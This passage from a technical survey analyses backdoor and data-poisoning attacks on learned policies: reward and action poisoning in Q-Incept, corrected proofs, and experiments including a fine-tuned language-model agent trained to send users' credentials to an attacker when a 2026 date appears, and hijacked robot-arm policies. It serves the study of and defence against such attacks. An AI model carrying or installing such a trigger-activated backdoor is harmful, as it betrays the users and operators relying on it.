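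$$a^*=\arg\max_a Q^{M'}_\pi(s,a)$$

instead, where $Q^{M'}_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$ in $M'$. The target action therefore has the consequences of the best action in the clean state.

Let $r$ be the natural reward of the executed action and $\hat r$ the natural reward of the step before. The agent receives

$$\min\left[r+\frac{\hat r-L}{\gamma},\;U\right] \text{ for the target action}, \qquad \max\left[r-\frac{U-\hat r}{\gamma},\;L\right] \text{ for any other.}$$

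The fractions arise because the attacker must keep earlier decisions unchanged. A bonus of $b$ in a triggered state adds $\gamma b$ to the value of the step before, so the attacker lowers that step's reward by $\gamma b$. That reward can fall only from $\hat r$ to $L$, so the bonus can be at most $(\hat r-L)/\gamma$. The penalty is limited in the same way, because the attacker offsets it by raising the earlier reward, which cannot exceed $U$. The attacker corrects for the average change in reward, weighted by the policy's action probabilities in the triggered state.

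### The theorems and a gap in one lemma

By Theorem 1, the target action has the highest value in every triggered state, whatever the policy. The argument is the chain

$$Q(\delta(s),a^+)\;\ge\;Q(s,a^*)\;\ge\;Q(s,a)\;\ge\;Q(\delta(s),a),$$

where $a$ is any other action. The first inequality holds because the target action has the consequences of $a^*$ and never a lower reward. The second holds by the choice of $a^*$, and the third because other actions never receive more than their natural reward.

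Theorem 2 states that a policy is optimal on the clean states of $M'$ exactly when it is optimal in the original task $M$. The proof first uses Lemma 1, which shows that a policy optimal in $M'$ has the same value on clean states in both processes. Such a policy takes the target action whenever it meets the trigger. $M'$ then executes an action that is optimal in the clean version of the state, and the correction one step earlier cancels the bonus. The proof also uses Lemma 2, which shows that every policy's value on clean states is at least as high in $M'$ as in $M$, because replacing the target action with the best one cannot lower the value.

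Now suppose a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal in $M'$, but another policy $\pi'$ does better in $M$ from some clean state. The lemmas give

$$V^{M'}_{\pi'}\;\ge\;V^{M}_{\pi'}\;>\;V^{M}_{\pi^*}\;=\;V^{M'}_{\pi^*}$$

at that state, which contradicts the optimality of $\pi^*$ in $M'$.

Lemma 2 is false as stated, because its proof assumes that the policy chooses the same actions with and without the mark. Take the earlier stop-sign example, in which braking at the sign is worth 7.2 and a crash is worth −9. Consider a policy that brakes at plain signs but turns off the road and crashes at stickered ones, where the target action is to accelerate. If the next sign carries the sticker with probability 1 percent in $M'$, the value of the state before it is lower in $M'$ than in $M$ by $0.01\times0.9\times16.2$, or about 0.15. The same policy can be optimal in $M$, where no stickers occur, without being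 optimal in $M'$, so one direction of Theorem 2 fails as well. (The published proof of that direction applies Lemma 2 with the inequality reversed.)

The direction the attacker needs still holds and can be proved directly. After the cancellation, every action executed in $M'$ is an action of the original task and earns its natural reward, so no policy can earn more than the best achievable value $V^*(s)$ from a clean state $s$. A policy that is optimal in $M$ and takes the target action on triggered states earns exactly $V^*(s)$. Every other optimal policy of $M'$ must earn the same, so each action it takes on a clean state must be optimal in $M$. The published rewards include the correction only on steps that start from a clean state, so the attacker must either avoid marking two states in a row or extend the correction to that case.

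### When the reward bounds bind

Theorem 1 is meant to guarantee that the target action is uniquely best, but the published proof only shows that no other action is better. The proof also drops the outer minimum and maximum from the reward formula "without loss of generality". The target action would always beat every other action by at least $(U-L)/\gamma$ if the formula had no outer minimum and maximum, but including them can eliminate that margin.

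If $a^*$ differs from the target action, it is the closest competitor. The two actions have the same consequences in the triggered state, so their values differ only by the bonus and the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the target action's lead over $a^*$ is as follows.

| Reward of the step before | Natural reward of $a^*$ | Bonus for the target action | Penalty for $a^*$ | Lead of the target action |
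|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With deterministic rewards, the two actions tie exactly when both natural rewards equal $L$ or both equal $U$. An optimal policy may then ignore the trigger. Such ties are common in tasks with rare rewards. For example, if a car earns 1 on arrival and 0 on every other step, nearly all triggered states are in the first row of the table.

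Even the Prosper example depends on the step before. Moving to Prosper pays 0, so the target action's value reaches 10 only if the previous reward was at least 0.9. After a reward of 0, the formula gives no bonus and both actions are worth 9. (At the first step of an episode there is no earlier decision to protect, so the attacker can pay the full bonus.)

The attacker could break ties through the dynamics by giving every non-target action the consequences of the worst action, which resembles the punishment in Daze. The target action would then be strictly best wherever the clean actions differ in value. The practical attack of Rathbun and colleagues breaks ties with larger reward changes, which preserve clean behavior somewhat less well.

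### From exact values to estimates

The construction requires the exact value of every action under the current policy, which a real attacker doesn't have. Q-Incept, the practical version, trains its own value network on the agent's clean experience using DQN, a standard algorithm for estimating action values. After each episode, it selects a share $\beta$ of the steps, favoring those where the estimated value of the action taken is far above or below an average under the current policy.

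The attack adds the mark to the selected steps and records the target action where the estimate is above average. It then sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is the target, and to the lowest otherwise. It also adjusts the previous reward as far as the range allows. Steps with poor outcomes are also useful, because the learner can use them to learn that other actions turn out badly when the mark is present. On most tasks, Q-Incept changed the action on about half of the steps it poisoned.

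The theorems don't cover this algorithm. An action with an above-average estimate may not be the best one. The estimates are also unreliable early in training, so the attack starts only after 4 to 10 percent of training is over. The printed algorithm also doesn't exclude steps where the agent really took the target action and got a bad result. Such a step enters the data as the target action followed by its true consequences, so only the raised reward makes the action look good.

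Using the full reward range can also distort clean decisions. If a step and the one before it both naturally have a reward of 0, the attacker can raise the later reward to 1 but can't lower the earlier one to compensate. The same problem arises with the slow and fast routes under fixed rewards, where the agent prefers the slow route when $\gamma>1-\beta$. That requires a discount factor above 0.997 at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, and above 0.9 at 10 percent.

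### Results on seven tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept against PPO on four Atari games, a network-defence exercise (CAGE-2), a simplified driving task (Highway Merge) and a simulated robot car (Safety Car). All attacks had to keep their rewards within the range observed so far. The table gives averages over five training runs at the higher of two poisoning rates. The "older attacks" column shows the better of the SleeperNets and TrojDRL results.

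| Task | Poisoning rate | Attack success, Q-Incept | Attack success, older attacks | Clean return, Q-Incept | Clean return, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 18,381 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 4.4% | 392.3 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 13.5% | 583.0 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 460.8 | 476.5 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 12.00 | 12.03 |
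| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 5.6% | −45.49 | −45.17 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 14.85 | 15.17 |

Clean returns stayed within 8 percent of the unpoisoned ones, and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs except in Highway Merge, where the return fell by 2 percent but unpoisoned runs had a standard deviation of only 0.01. These figures measure only overall return, whereas Theorem 2 covers every clean state.

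To isolate the effect of altering actions, the researchers ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 with the same selection of steps and the same reward changes, but without altering the recorded actions. Attack success fell from 93.2 percent to below 5 percent. In Breakout, however, SleeperNets reached 100 percent without changing any actions. The target action in Breakout is to do nothing, which often does the player little harm, so a reward within the range can be enough for the attack to succeed. In Frogger, where moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game, the older attacks almost always failed.

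Like SleeperNets, Q-Incept needed a minimum poisoning rate in practice. On Q\*bert, it succeeded in 98.3 percent of cases at a rate of 0.03 percent, but in only 21.1 percent at 0.01 percent. On CAGE-2, success rose from about 31 percent at a rate of 0.5 percent to 100 percent at 1.5 percent. On Pacman, lowering the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 percent reduced average success to 60.1 percent. The standard deviation was 46 points, which suggests that the policy learned the trigger in some runs and hardly learned it in others.

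Q-Incept also worked against a DQN learner on Q\*bert, with 92.6 percent success at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. DQN reuses old experience, so a step poisoned early may no longer fit the current value estimates. The researchers therefore poisoned the data each time the learner drew them from storage. The attack also has to find the action with the highest estimated value, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* notes that this step is not straightforward to extend to continuous actions.

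### Why Highway Merge resists

According to Farama's documentation, the car in this task approaches a junction where other vehicles join the motorway. It earns rewards for keeping up its speed, avoiding collisions and making room for the other vehicles. The attacker's target action is to merge right, which can cause a crash.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low success rate. Rewards are always positive, so the attacker can't impose a real penalty for ignoring the trigger. A crash ends the episode at once, so the agent loses all later rewards. And agents learn the task very quickly, which leaves the attacker's value network little time to catch up.

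The first two reasons can't be the whole explanation, because both apply in the Prosper example and exact inception can overcome them there. The third has direct experimental support, since success rose from 61.6 to 93.4 percent when the researchers gave the attack a value network already trained to convergence. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor estimates of which actions were good.

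Too little poisoned data is a less likely cause. Training lasted only 100,000 steps, so a 10 percent poisoning rate allows at most 10,000 poisoned steps, but the attack on Q\*bert reached 98.3 percent success with at most 4,500 poisoned steps out of 15 million. The genuine crashes that the algorithm can record under the target action may also do more harm in this task than in others, although no experiment isolates their effect.

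### The altered label in cloning and in reinforcement learning

An attack on behaviour cloning can use any marked frame, but inception needs frames with good outcomes, because the label determines which action gets credit for the outcome. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on backdoors in controllers for mobile networks, describes Q-Incept as working "through credit assignment". The mismatch between an altered label and the frames that follow makes the target action look safe in inception, whereas in cloning it is a side effect.

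Unlike behavior cloning, reinforcement learning on a fixed set of recordings can also use rewards. *CS-GBA* (2026), an attack on this kind of learning, gives its poisoned examples a high reward, for instance the 75th percentile, so that the learner will adopt the action in those examples.

A reinforcement learner that collects its own data can normally correct a wrong value estimate by acting on it. If it overestimates the value of accelerating at a stop sign, it accelerates, crashes and lowers the estimate. Q-Incept avoids this correction by adding the mark only after the episode has ended. The agent never faces a triggered input during training, so it never observes what the target action does there.

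This protection depends on the trigger never appearing in the clean task. In the stop-sign example, if some signs in the clean task carry the sticker by chance, the agent will accelerate at them and crash. With rewards between −1 and 1, accelerating yields 2 more than braking on a poisoned visit and 16.2 less on a clean one. If the values of all other states are held fixed, the learner prefers to accelerate only when more than 89 percent of visits to such signs are poisoned, compared with 94 percent under SleeperNets and 50 percent for a cloned policy.

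## Experiments on cloned and fine-tuned policies

For a cloned policy whose clean and triggered inputs never coincide, the theory predicts that attack success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. It also predicts that the policy's actions on clean inputs stay the same however many poisoned examples there are. Researchers have trained policies on poisoned data for driving, walking, running shell commands and moving objects with a robot arm. Most wanted to demonstrate an attack rather than test the theory, but many of their measurements are relevant to these predictions.

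### A driving policy with correct labels

In the clean-label attack of Kalra and colleagues, a red patch on 5 percent of the "gas" frames (2.31 percent of all the data) was enough to control the racing policy. The patch also worked at every larger share they tested, up to 100 percent. The average reward stayed close to normal until the patch was on 70 to 80 percent of the gas frames, then dropped sharply, and collapsed at 100 percent.

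They put the collapse down to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that marking a frame removes it from the clean data. Suppose that on some stretch of road the demonstrator presses gas 80 percent of the time and does nothing otherwise. If a share $f$ of the gas frames carries the patch, an unrestricted learner presses gas on unmarked frames with probability

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-f)}{0.8\,(1-f)+0.2}.$$

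This is 0.79 at $f=5\%$, 0.5 at 75% and 0 at 100%, where the data contain no unmarked frames with gas. The reward curve has about the shape expected from these values.

Separation alone doesn't explain how well a trigger works. A fixed patch of random noise is as absent from clean frames as a red patch, but with 5 percent of the gas frames marked, the noise patch reached 80 percent control and the red patch 96 percent. The noise patch needed 20 to 25 percent of the gas frames marked to reach near-perfect control. As with the faint patches on handwritten digits, the network seems to need more examples to learn a less conspicuous mark.

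Because the labels were correct, this study is better evidence about whether the attack succeeds than about whether the policy stays the same on clean frames. An attacker who alters labels can also supply marked bends labelled "gas", which should make the attack easier. But this gives two nearly identical frames different actions, and fitting both could distort the policy on clean frames, an effect that a study with correct labels can't measure.

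### Walking and driving with altered actions

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, came closer to a direct test. They poisoned recordings for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions. They added a mark to 10 percent of the examples, replaced the action in each with a harmful one and raised the reward. One of their nine learners was plain behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, so the attack on it consists only of marked states with altered actions.

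The table gives the cloned policies' average returns on three simulated robots and a lane-keeping task. In both triggered columns, each episode has about 20 marked steps.

| Task | No trigger | Marked steps spread out | Marked steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,544 | 1,497 | 699 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,174 | 3,729 | 2,296 |
| Walker2D | 835 | 608 | 303 |
| Carla-Lane | 400 | 315 | 207 |

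Altered actions give a cloned policy a harmful response to the mark. Marked steps did less damage when they were spread out than when they were consecutive, probably because the policy has no chance to recover between consecutive steps. The damage was measured in returns, which don't show how often the policy took the intended action.

Averaged over all nine learners and four tasks, poisoning lowered the clean return by 3.4 percent. Gong and colleagues also tried adding the poisoned examples to the dataset instead of overwriting clean ones. Adding examples with new states doesn't change what a tabular policy does on clean states. In the experiment, however, adding the poisoned examples lowered the clean return by 8.7 percent on Hopper and 5.6 percent on Walker2D, about as much as overwriting did, so missing clean examples can't be the main cause of the drop.

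Overlap between clean and triggered states is a plausible cause. On the robots, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values, which clean states can come close to by chance. *CS-GBA* (January 2026) tests this idea with CQL, an offline learner that lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, it compares the median trigger with one that sets a reading to a high value that rarely occurs together with the other readings. On Hopper, the clean return was 978 with the median trigger and 1,941 with the rare one, against roughly 2,000 without poison. When the trigger was present every ten steps, the return was close to 30 for both.

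The damage from overlap was much smaller on the other two robots, 7 percent on Walker2D and less than 1 percent on Half-Cheetah. Hopper falls over easily, so a few wrong actions can end an episode that could have lasted 1,000 steps. The mixture formula, if it applies to this learner at all, limits the change to about 5 percent of clean decisions, which doesn't guarantee anything about the return over 1,000 steps. Separation didn't fully protect Hopper either. Doubling the poisoning rate to 10 percent with the rare mark reduced its clean return to 937.

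### Number or share

*SilentCall* (September 2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The policy is Qwen3-4B, a language model that carries out software tasks by issuing shell commands. Fine-tuning it on recorded conversations is behaviour cloning, with the commands as actions. The trigger is a system date in 2026, and the target action is an extra command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Each poisoned conversation is identical to a clean one except for the extra command and the date, which is earlier in the clean version.

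The 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The researchers counted the backdoor as installed if the extra command appeared in at least 90 percent of responses to triggered requests. The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or with 750 when they made up 49 percent of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It varied less regularly with the poisoned share of the data. The backdoor installed in 22 of 48 runs where the share was 25 to 35 percent, but in only 6 of 17 where it was 35 to 45 percent.

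This agrees with the theory's prediction that the number matters, but two features of the design weaken the evidence. First, every run made two passes through its data, so runs with less data also had fewer updates. The run with 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples had about 97 updates, while the run with the same poisoned examples and 3,181 clean ones had about 246, so the failure at 49 percent may be partly due to short training. Second, the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four.

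Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on a much wider range of dataset sizes, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant. *SilentCall* gives that number as about 250. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. These backdoors changed the text a model writes rather than the actions of a policy, but in both cases the model learns to predict the recorded output from the input.

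Souly and colleagues also varied model size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger models did not need more poison. Manoj and Blum's bound on the number of poisoned examples needed allows that number to rise steeply with model size, so it is consistent with this result but doesn't explain it. The bound also doesn't explain the role of chance in *SilentCall*. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in random seed had almost the same final training loss, but their attack success ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

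### How clean data keep the response conditional

The experiments gave less support to the prediction that the number of poisoned examples doesn't affect clean actions. In *SilentCall*, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2 percent of untriggered requests when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones. Only 7 of 27 were that selective when the poisoned examples were in the majority. This difference appeared even though the triggered and clean inputs don't overlap, since no clean conversation has a 2026 date.

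The majority threshold may explain this. A model that has learned the extra command but not its connection with the date effectively receives the $N$ poisoned and $B$ clean examples as the same input. It therefore issues the extra command every time when $N>B$ and never when $N<B$. With only 795 clean examples, the installed models did issue it on a median of 94 percent of untriggered requests.

The threshold also makes the failure at 49 percent less surprising, because 49 percent is still a minority. The smallest clean set had 795 examples, so clean examples were the majority in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a few hundred poisoned examples would be enough to install the command without the condition.

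The absolute number of clean examples could also explain the selectivity, and this explanation fits the theory better. Manoj and Blum's theorem requires enough clean data to make the clean error small, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. All 23 installed models with 3,181 clean examples were selective, and none of the 11 with 795 were. But no run combined 3,181 clean examples with a larger number of poisoned ones, which would distinguish the two explanations.

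Even the selective models changed slightly on clean inputs. With 3,181 training examples of each kind, the poisoned model issued the extra command on 0.3 percent of untriggered requests when it always took its most probable output. When it sampled from its own probabilities, the rate was 0.8 percent, compared with zero for a model trained on the clean half alone. At a rate of 0.8 percent, the chance of at least one unwanted command in 200 independent requests is about 80 percent. Accuracy on the legitimate commands did not reveal this change, since it was 88.0 percent for the poisoned model and 87.7 percent for the clean one.

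### Robot arms that carry out a whole movement

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026) tested four policies that map camera images and written instructions to robot movements. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when the trigger object was in view, and instead pick up the object and put it on a plate. With 1 percent of the demonstrations poisoned, the policies did this in 78.2 percent of simulated trials, compared with 15.5 percent for the strongest earlier attack. Without the trigger, their success rate on the original tasks averaged 3.8 percentage points below published figures for unpoisoned policies, though those evaluations may have used different protocols.

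The attacker in this study controls both the training and the data. The new method first optimises the trigger object's appearance, size and position. It then trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network, so that clean and poisoned demonstrations update different weights, and merges both adapters into one network. The researchers varied these parts on one policy and one group of tasks.

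| Trigger object | Training | Target movement completed | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two adapters | 20.4% | 95.2% |
| Optimised | One shared adapter | 68.8% | 89.2% |
| Optimised | Two adapters | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The choice of trigger mattered much more than separating the updates. With a good trigger, the attack succeeded in most trials even with a single shared adapter, though clean success fell by six points.

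When the earlier attacks failed, it was rarely because the policy didn't respond to the trigger. In the trials broken down by stage, the robot nearly always moved towards the object. Under GoBA, one of the earlier attacks, half of all trials then failed between lifting the object and releasing it. Measuring success only on single triggered actions would therefore have hidden the low success rate for the whole movement. On a physical arm, with two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations per task, the new attack completed the movement in 46 of 80 trials.

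Further training on clean demonstrations only partly removed the response. After 5,000 additional steps, the robot still completed the target movement in 73.4 percent of trials, down from 86.4 percent. This is roughly what separation predicts, because clean data contain no triggered inputs and so do not directly train the policy to change its actions on them.

### Do conflicting gradients contradict the theory?

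In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) report a much worse outcome for ordinary poisoning. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, one of the same four robot policies, with 5 percent poisoned data. A standard patch attack reached its target in 0.8 percent of trials, and success on clean tasks was only 4.5 percent. The best of the earlier attacks they adapted reached 13.1 and 17.5 percent on the same tasks.

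They attribute the failures to interference between gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For one of the failed attacks, the cosine between the gradients of the clean and poisoned losses settled at about −0.4, so a step that reduces one loss tends to increase the other. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found a weaker conflict under shared training, with an average cosine of −0.10.

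Whether such a conflict prevents learning depends on the poisoning rate. Write $g_c$ and $g_p$ for the gradients of the average clean and poisoned losses. A small training step moves the weights against $(1-\rho)g_c+\rho g_p$, and this lowers the poisoned loss only if

$$\frac{\|g_p\|}{\|g_c\|} > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\bigl(-\cos(g_c,g_p)\bigr).$$

The poisoned gradient has to be 7.6 times as long as the clean one at $\rho=5\%$ and a cosine of −0.4, and about ten times as long at $\rho=1\%$ and a cosine of −0.10. Early in training, the clean gradient is large and can outweigh the poisoned one. It shrinks as the policy fits the clean data, and the poisoned examples can then take effect. The share of poisoned data can therefore determine how long learning takes, even if the number of poisoned examples determines how well the response generalises.

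The theorems on policy classes don't cover any of this, because they assume the learner has already found the best fit. A negative cosine also doesn't show that no policy can minimise both losses, because the gradients may well conflict during training even when one policy does. At that policy, both gradients are zero. If no policy minimises both losses, their weighted gradients cancel at the best compromise, so the cosine there is exactly −1.

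A persistent conflict can therefore arise because no policy in the class can do both jobs, as with the linear controller that could not cancel its steering, or because training has not found a policy that can. The second explanation is more likely for the robots, because merging the two adapters produces a network of the original shape that does both jobs fairly well. A single adapter may still be too limited to do both, since it can change the network in fewer ways than two merged adapters can.

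Interference also doesn't explain all of the results in *ATAAT*. On another group of tasks, the researchers removed a hidden perturbation that their method uses to keep the gradients apart. Attack success fell from 84.7 to 3.2 percent, as interference would predict, but clean success stayed at 88.1 percent. If conflicting labels alone were enough to ruin the clean policy, it should have collapsed here too. In the November study, the earlier attacks at 1 percent poisoning likewise left OpenVLA with a clean success rate of almost 70 percent. Ordinary training can also make weak triggers work when more of the data is poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, the image triggers that did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1 percent all succeeded reliably at about 5 percent, although the effect on clean performance varied.

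### Predictions and results

| Prediction, given complete separation | Result |
|---|---|
| The number of poisoned examples matters, not their share | Held over a 43-fold range of data in language models; *SilentCall* agrees over a narrower range |
| Extra poisoned examples leave clean actions unchanged | Failed in *SilentCall* when poison outnumbered clean data |
| Action probabilities on clean inputs stay exactly the same | Failed slightly, with 0.8 percent unwanted commands |
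| Clean training does not remove the triggered response | Mostly held for a robot policy |
| A learner finds a policy that does both jobs if one exists | Often failed for robots under ordinary training |

Several predictions remain untested for cloned policies. None of these experiments varied how often the mark occurs naturally in the clean task, although the mixture formula gives an exact threshold for it. None of the robot studies varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed. The driving, walking and robot studies measure clean preservation by reward or task success. Testing whether individual actions changed would require comparing poisoned and unpoisoned policies on the same clean inputs, and repeating the unpoisoned training to measure how much unpoisoned policies differ from each other.

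## Inputs that are neither clean nor exactly triggered

The theorems cover clean inputs and inputs with exactly the mark that the trigger function adds. They don't cover a stop sign with a faded sticker, a sticker of another colour, or the right sticker in a scene unlike any in the training data. On such inputs, as in the unfamiliar states after a triggered action, an unrestricted learner can choose any action without increasing its training loss.

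### Two policies and a faded sticker

Suppose a policy receives two numbers, $u$ and $m$. $u$ measures how strongly the scene calls for braking, and is spread evenly between 1 and 3 at stop signs and between −3 and −1 on open road. $m$ is the strength of the sticker, which is 0 in clean inputs and 1 in triggered ones. The policy brakes when $u>km$, where $k$ is a constant.

Every $k\ge3$ fits the clean and exactly triggered inputs perfectly. Without a sticker the policy brakes at signs and nowhere else, and with a full-strength sticker it always accelerates. Under Manoj and Blum's theorem, the learner can therefore return $k=4$ or $k=6$, and no test on these inputs can distinguish the two policies. With a half-strength sticker, the policy brakes only when $u>k/2$, so it accelerates at half of the signs if $k=4$ and at all of them if $k=6$.

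A theorem about a specific learner can settle the question. The regularised linear classifier from the one-poison attack, with a very large $C$ and plenty of data, returns $k=4$, because this choice gives the smallest weights that achieve the required margin. Flynn and colleagues' formulas also cover marks that are weaker in use than in training. Both results concern linear learners, and the evidence for deep networks is mostly experimental.

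### Other routes to the same response

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched poisoned image classifiers for other inputs that activate the planted response. They split each network into a part that turns an image into 512 features, $\varphi(x)$, and a final layer that turns the features into a score for each class. The backdoor direction is the average shift that the trigger causes in the features, scaled to length 1:

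$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}.$$

They then moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$. The average probability of the target class rose from 7 percent to about 90 percent at 60 percent of the way to the triggered features, and to close to 100 percent at the full distance. A partial shift in the features is therefore often enough to produce the target class, although a sticker at 60 percent strength does not necessarily shift the features by 60 percent.

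They attribute this to a large component $v$ along $d$ in the final layer's weights for the target class. Any change to the image that moves the features a distance $\lambda$ along $d$ adds $v\lambda$ to the target's score. They searched for such changes by adjusting each pixel by at most 32 of 255 levels, and reached the target class for 63 to 100 percent of images, depending on the dataset, network and trigger. On CIFAR-10, one repair method reduced the original trigger's success rate to 7 to 10 percent, but a new search on the repaired networks still succeeded for 63 to 85 percent of images.

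It is less clear whether these images exploit the planted response, because Abad and colleagues report no targeted search on unpoisoned networks, which are also vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that optimised patches can succeed more than half the time even against normally trained object detectors.

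The argument that alternative triggers must exist is also incomplete. A continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features can't be one-to-one, so some different images must share the same features, but a small change to a given clean image still may not produce the triggered features.

The results also do not show that accidental activation is likely. The search tailored each change to one image, and searching for changes that caused any wrong answer rarely produced the target class. In language models, however, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trained trigger, and the trigger in other positions, also activated the response.

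### Side-effect inputs

Reese and colleagues give a formal description of unintended activation as part of a theory of how hard backdoors are to detect. Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the target output, and $\delta(B)$ the same inputs with the trigger added. $P$ is the clean distribution. The theory uses three further quantities:

- $b$ is the weight of triggered inputs. The poisoned distribution gives each of them $b$ times the clean probability of its unmarked version, before rescaling. (The original symbol is $\beta$, which here already stands for a poisoning rate.)
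- $\kappa=P(B)/P(\delta(B))$ compares how often the unmarked and marked versions occur in clean data. It is infinite under complete separation.
- $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the poisoned and clean distributions of input and output, restricted to triggered inputs and rescaled.

With $Z=1-P(\delta(B))+b\,P(B)$ as the rescaling factor and $\kappa b\ge1$, the total variation distance $D$ between the clean and poisoned distributions satisfies

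$$\left(\frac bZ-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)P(B)\;\le\;D\;\le\;\frac bZ\,P(B).$$

Under complete separation the two bounds coincide. If the trigger also works on every clean input, $D$ is simply the poisoning rate $\rho$.

A trained model can depart from this ideal in two ways. On "robust" inputs, a slightly altered trigger still works. "Side-effect inputs" carry no trigger but get a different output than an unpoisoned model would give. An example is the unwanted commands in *SilentCall*, which occurred on 0.8 percent of untriggered requests. To include both kinds of input, Reese and colleagues enlarge $\delta(B)$ to the set of all inputs on which the poisoned and unpoisoned models give different outputs, and state that the theorem still holds.

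Enlarging the set describes unintended activation but doesn't predict it. Finding the enlarged set requires knowing how the trained model behaves, so the theorem can't determine whether a sign with a faded sticker belongs to it. The enlarged trigger function must also turn one clean sign into many variants, such as signs with faded, torn or displaced stickers, and the definition doesn't specify how to divide the clean sign's probability among them.

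For deterministic policies under complete separation, the clean probability of the side-effect inputs is the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ in the earlier bound $H\varepsilon$. A theorem limiting side effects would therefore also limit how often poisoning changes a clean episode.

### Near misses with correct labels

An attacker can narrow the set of activating inputs by adding near misses to the training data and leaving their action labels correct. If near misses have density $r(s)$ and make up a share $\sigma$ of the data, the weight in the mixture formula becomes

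$$w(s)=\frac{\rho\,q(s)}{(1-\rho-\sigma)\,p(s)+\sigma\,r(s)+\rho\,q(s)}.$$

Where only $r$ is positive, $w$ is zero and an unrestricted learner takes the correct action.

A learner restricted to one class of policies can treat partial and full triggers differently only if some policy in that class does so. In the sticker example, braking at every sign with a half-strength sticker requires $k\le2$, but accelerating at every sign with a full-strength one requires $k\ge3$, so no policy of that form can do both. If the policy uses $m^2$ instead of $m$, then $k=3.5$ works, because the braking threshold is 0.875 at half strength and 3.5 at full strength. At strength 0.7, however, the same policy accelerates at about 36 percent of signs, because the near misses fixed its behaviour at half strength but not at higher strengths.

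Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used a driving simulator to test inputs that almost match a trigger. One trigger was two cars passing the victim's car at the same time, and the target action was a sudden left turn. They altered both actions and rewards in the poisoned data. When the training data contained no such near matches, a single passing car was enough to set off the turn.

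On the two harder maps, near-miss traffic made the poisoned car fail to reach its destination in 78 to 100 percent of drives. Training with near misses lowered the failure rate to 9 to 13 percent and did not reduce the average reward in drives without the trigger. Even an unpoisoned policy failed in 18 to 23 percent of ordinary drives on these maps, so the remaining failures may not be false activations.

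These tests used the same kind of near miss as the training data. The researchers scored how closely the other cars' movements matched a formal description of the trigger. A positive score counted as a match, and they used only movements scoring −15 or lower as near misses. The results therefore don't show what happens between −15 and 0, where movements most closely resemble the trigger without matching it.

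Reese and colleagues used the same method with image classifiers. They trained some models on correctly labelled images with marks of the wrong colour, in the wrong place or on the wrong class of object, so that only the intended combination would change the output.

### Several conditions at once

Training on near misses can also make a policy respond only when several marks appear together, but this again requires a suitable policy class. Suppose the sticker policy adds up the effects of three marks, with weights $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. Each pair of weights must sum to at most 1 for the policy to keep braking at every sign with just two marks, so all three sum to at most 1.5. Accelerating at every sign with all three marks requires a sum of at least 3. The policy therefore needs a feature that responds to the combination of marks.

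Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained SmolVLA on such combinations. SmolVLA is a behaviour-cloned robot policy that takes camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. Their trigger had three parts: altered joint readings, a pattern in the image and a tag in the instruction. A fifth of the demonstrations were poisoned, and these included all six partial combinations, labelled with correct actions. The full trigger produced the target action on 71 and 63 percent of test frames in the two datasets, and the partial combinations never did.

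A two-part trigger that used only the joint readings and the image pattern was less reliable. On one dataset, the full trigger worked on 79 percent of frames and partial triggers never worked. On the other, the full trigger worked on 43 percent of frames and partial triggers on 46 percent, so the policy had not learned to require both parts.

The tests of the image pattern alone were also lenient, because they used only half the pattern at half strength. When the researchers trained a version with an undivided pattern and tested that pattern alone at full strength, it produced the target action on 12 percent of frames.

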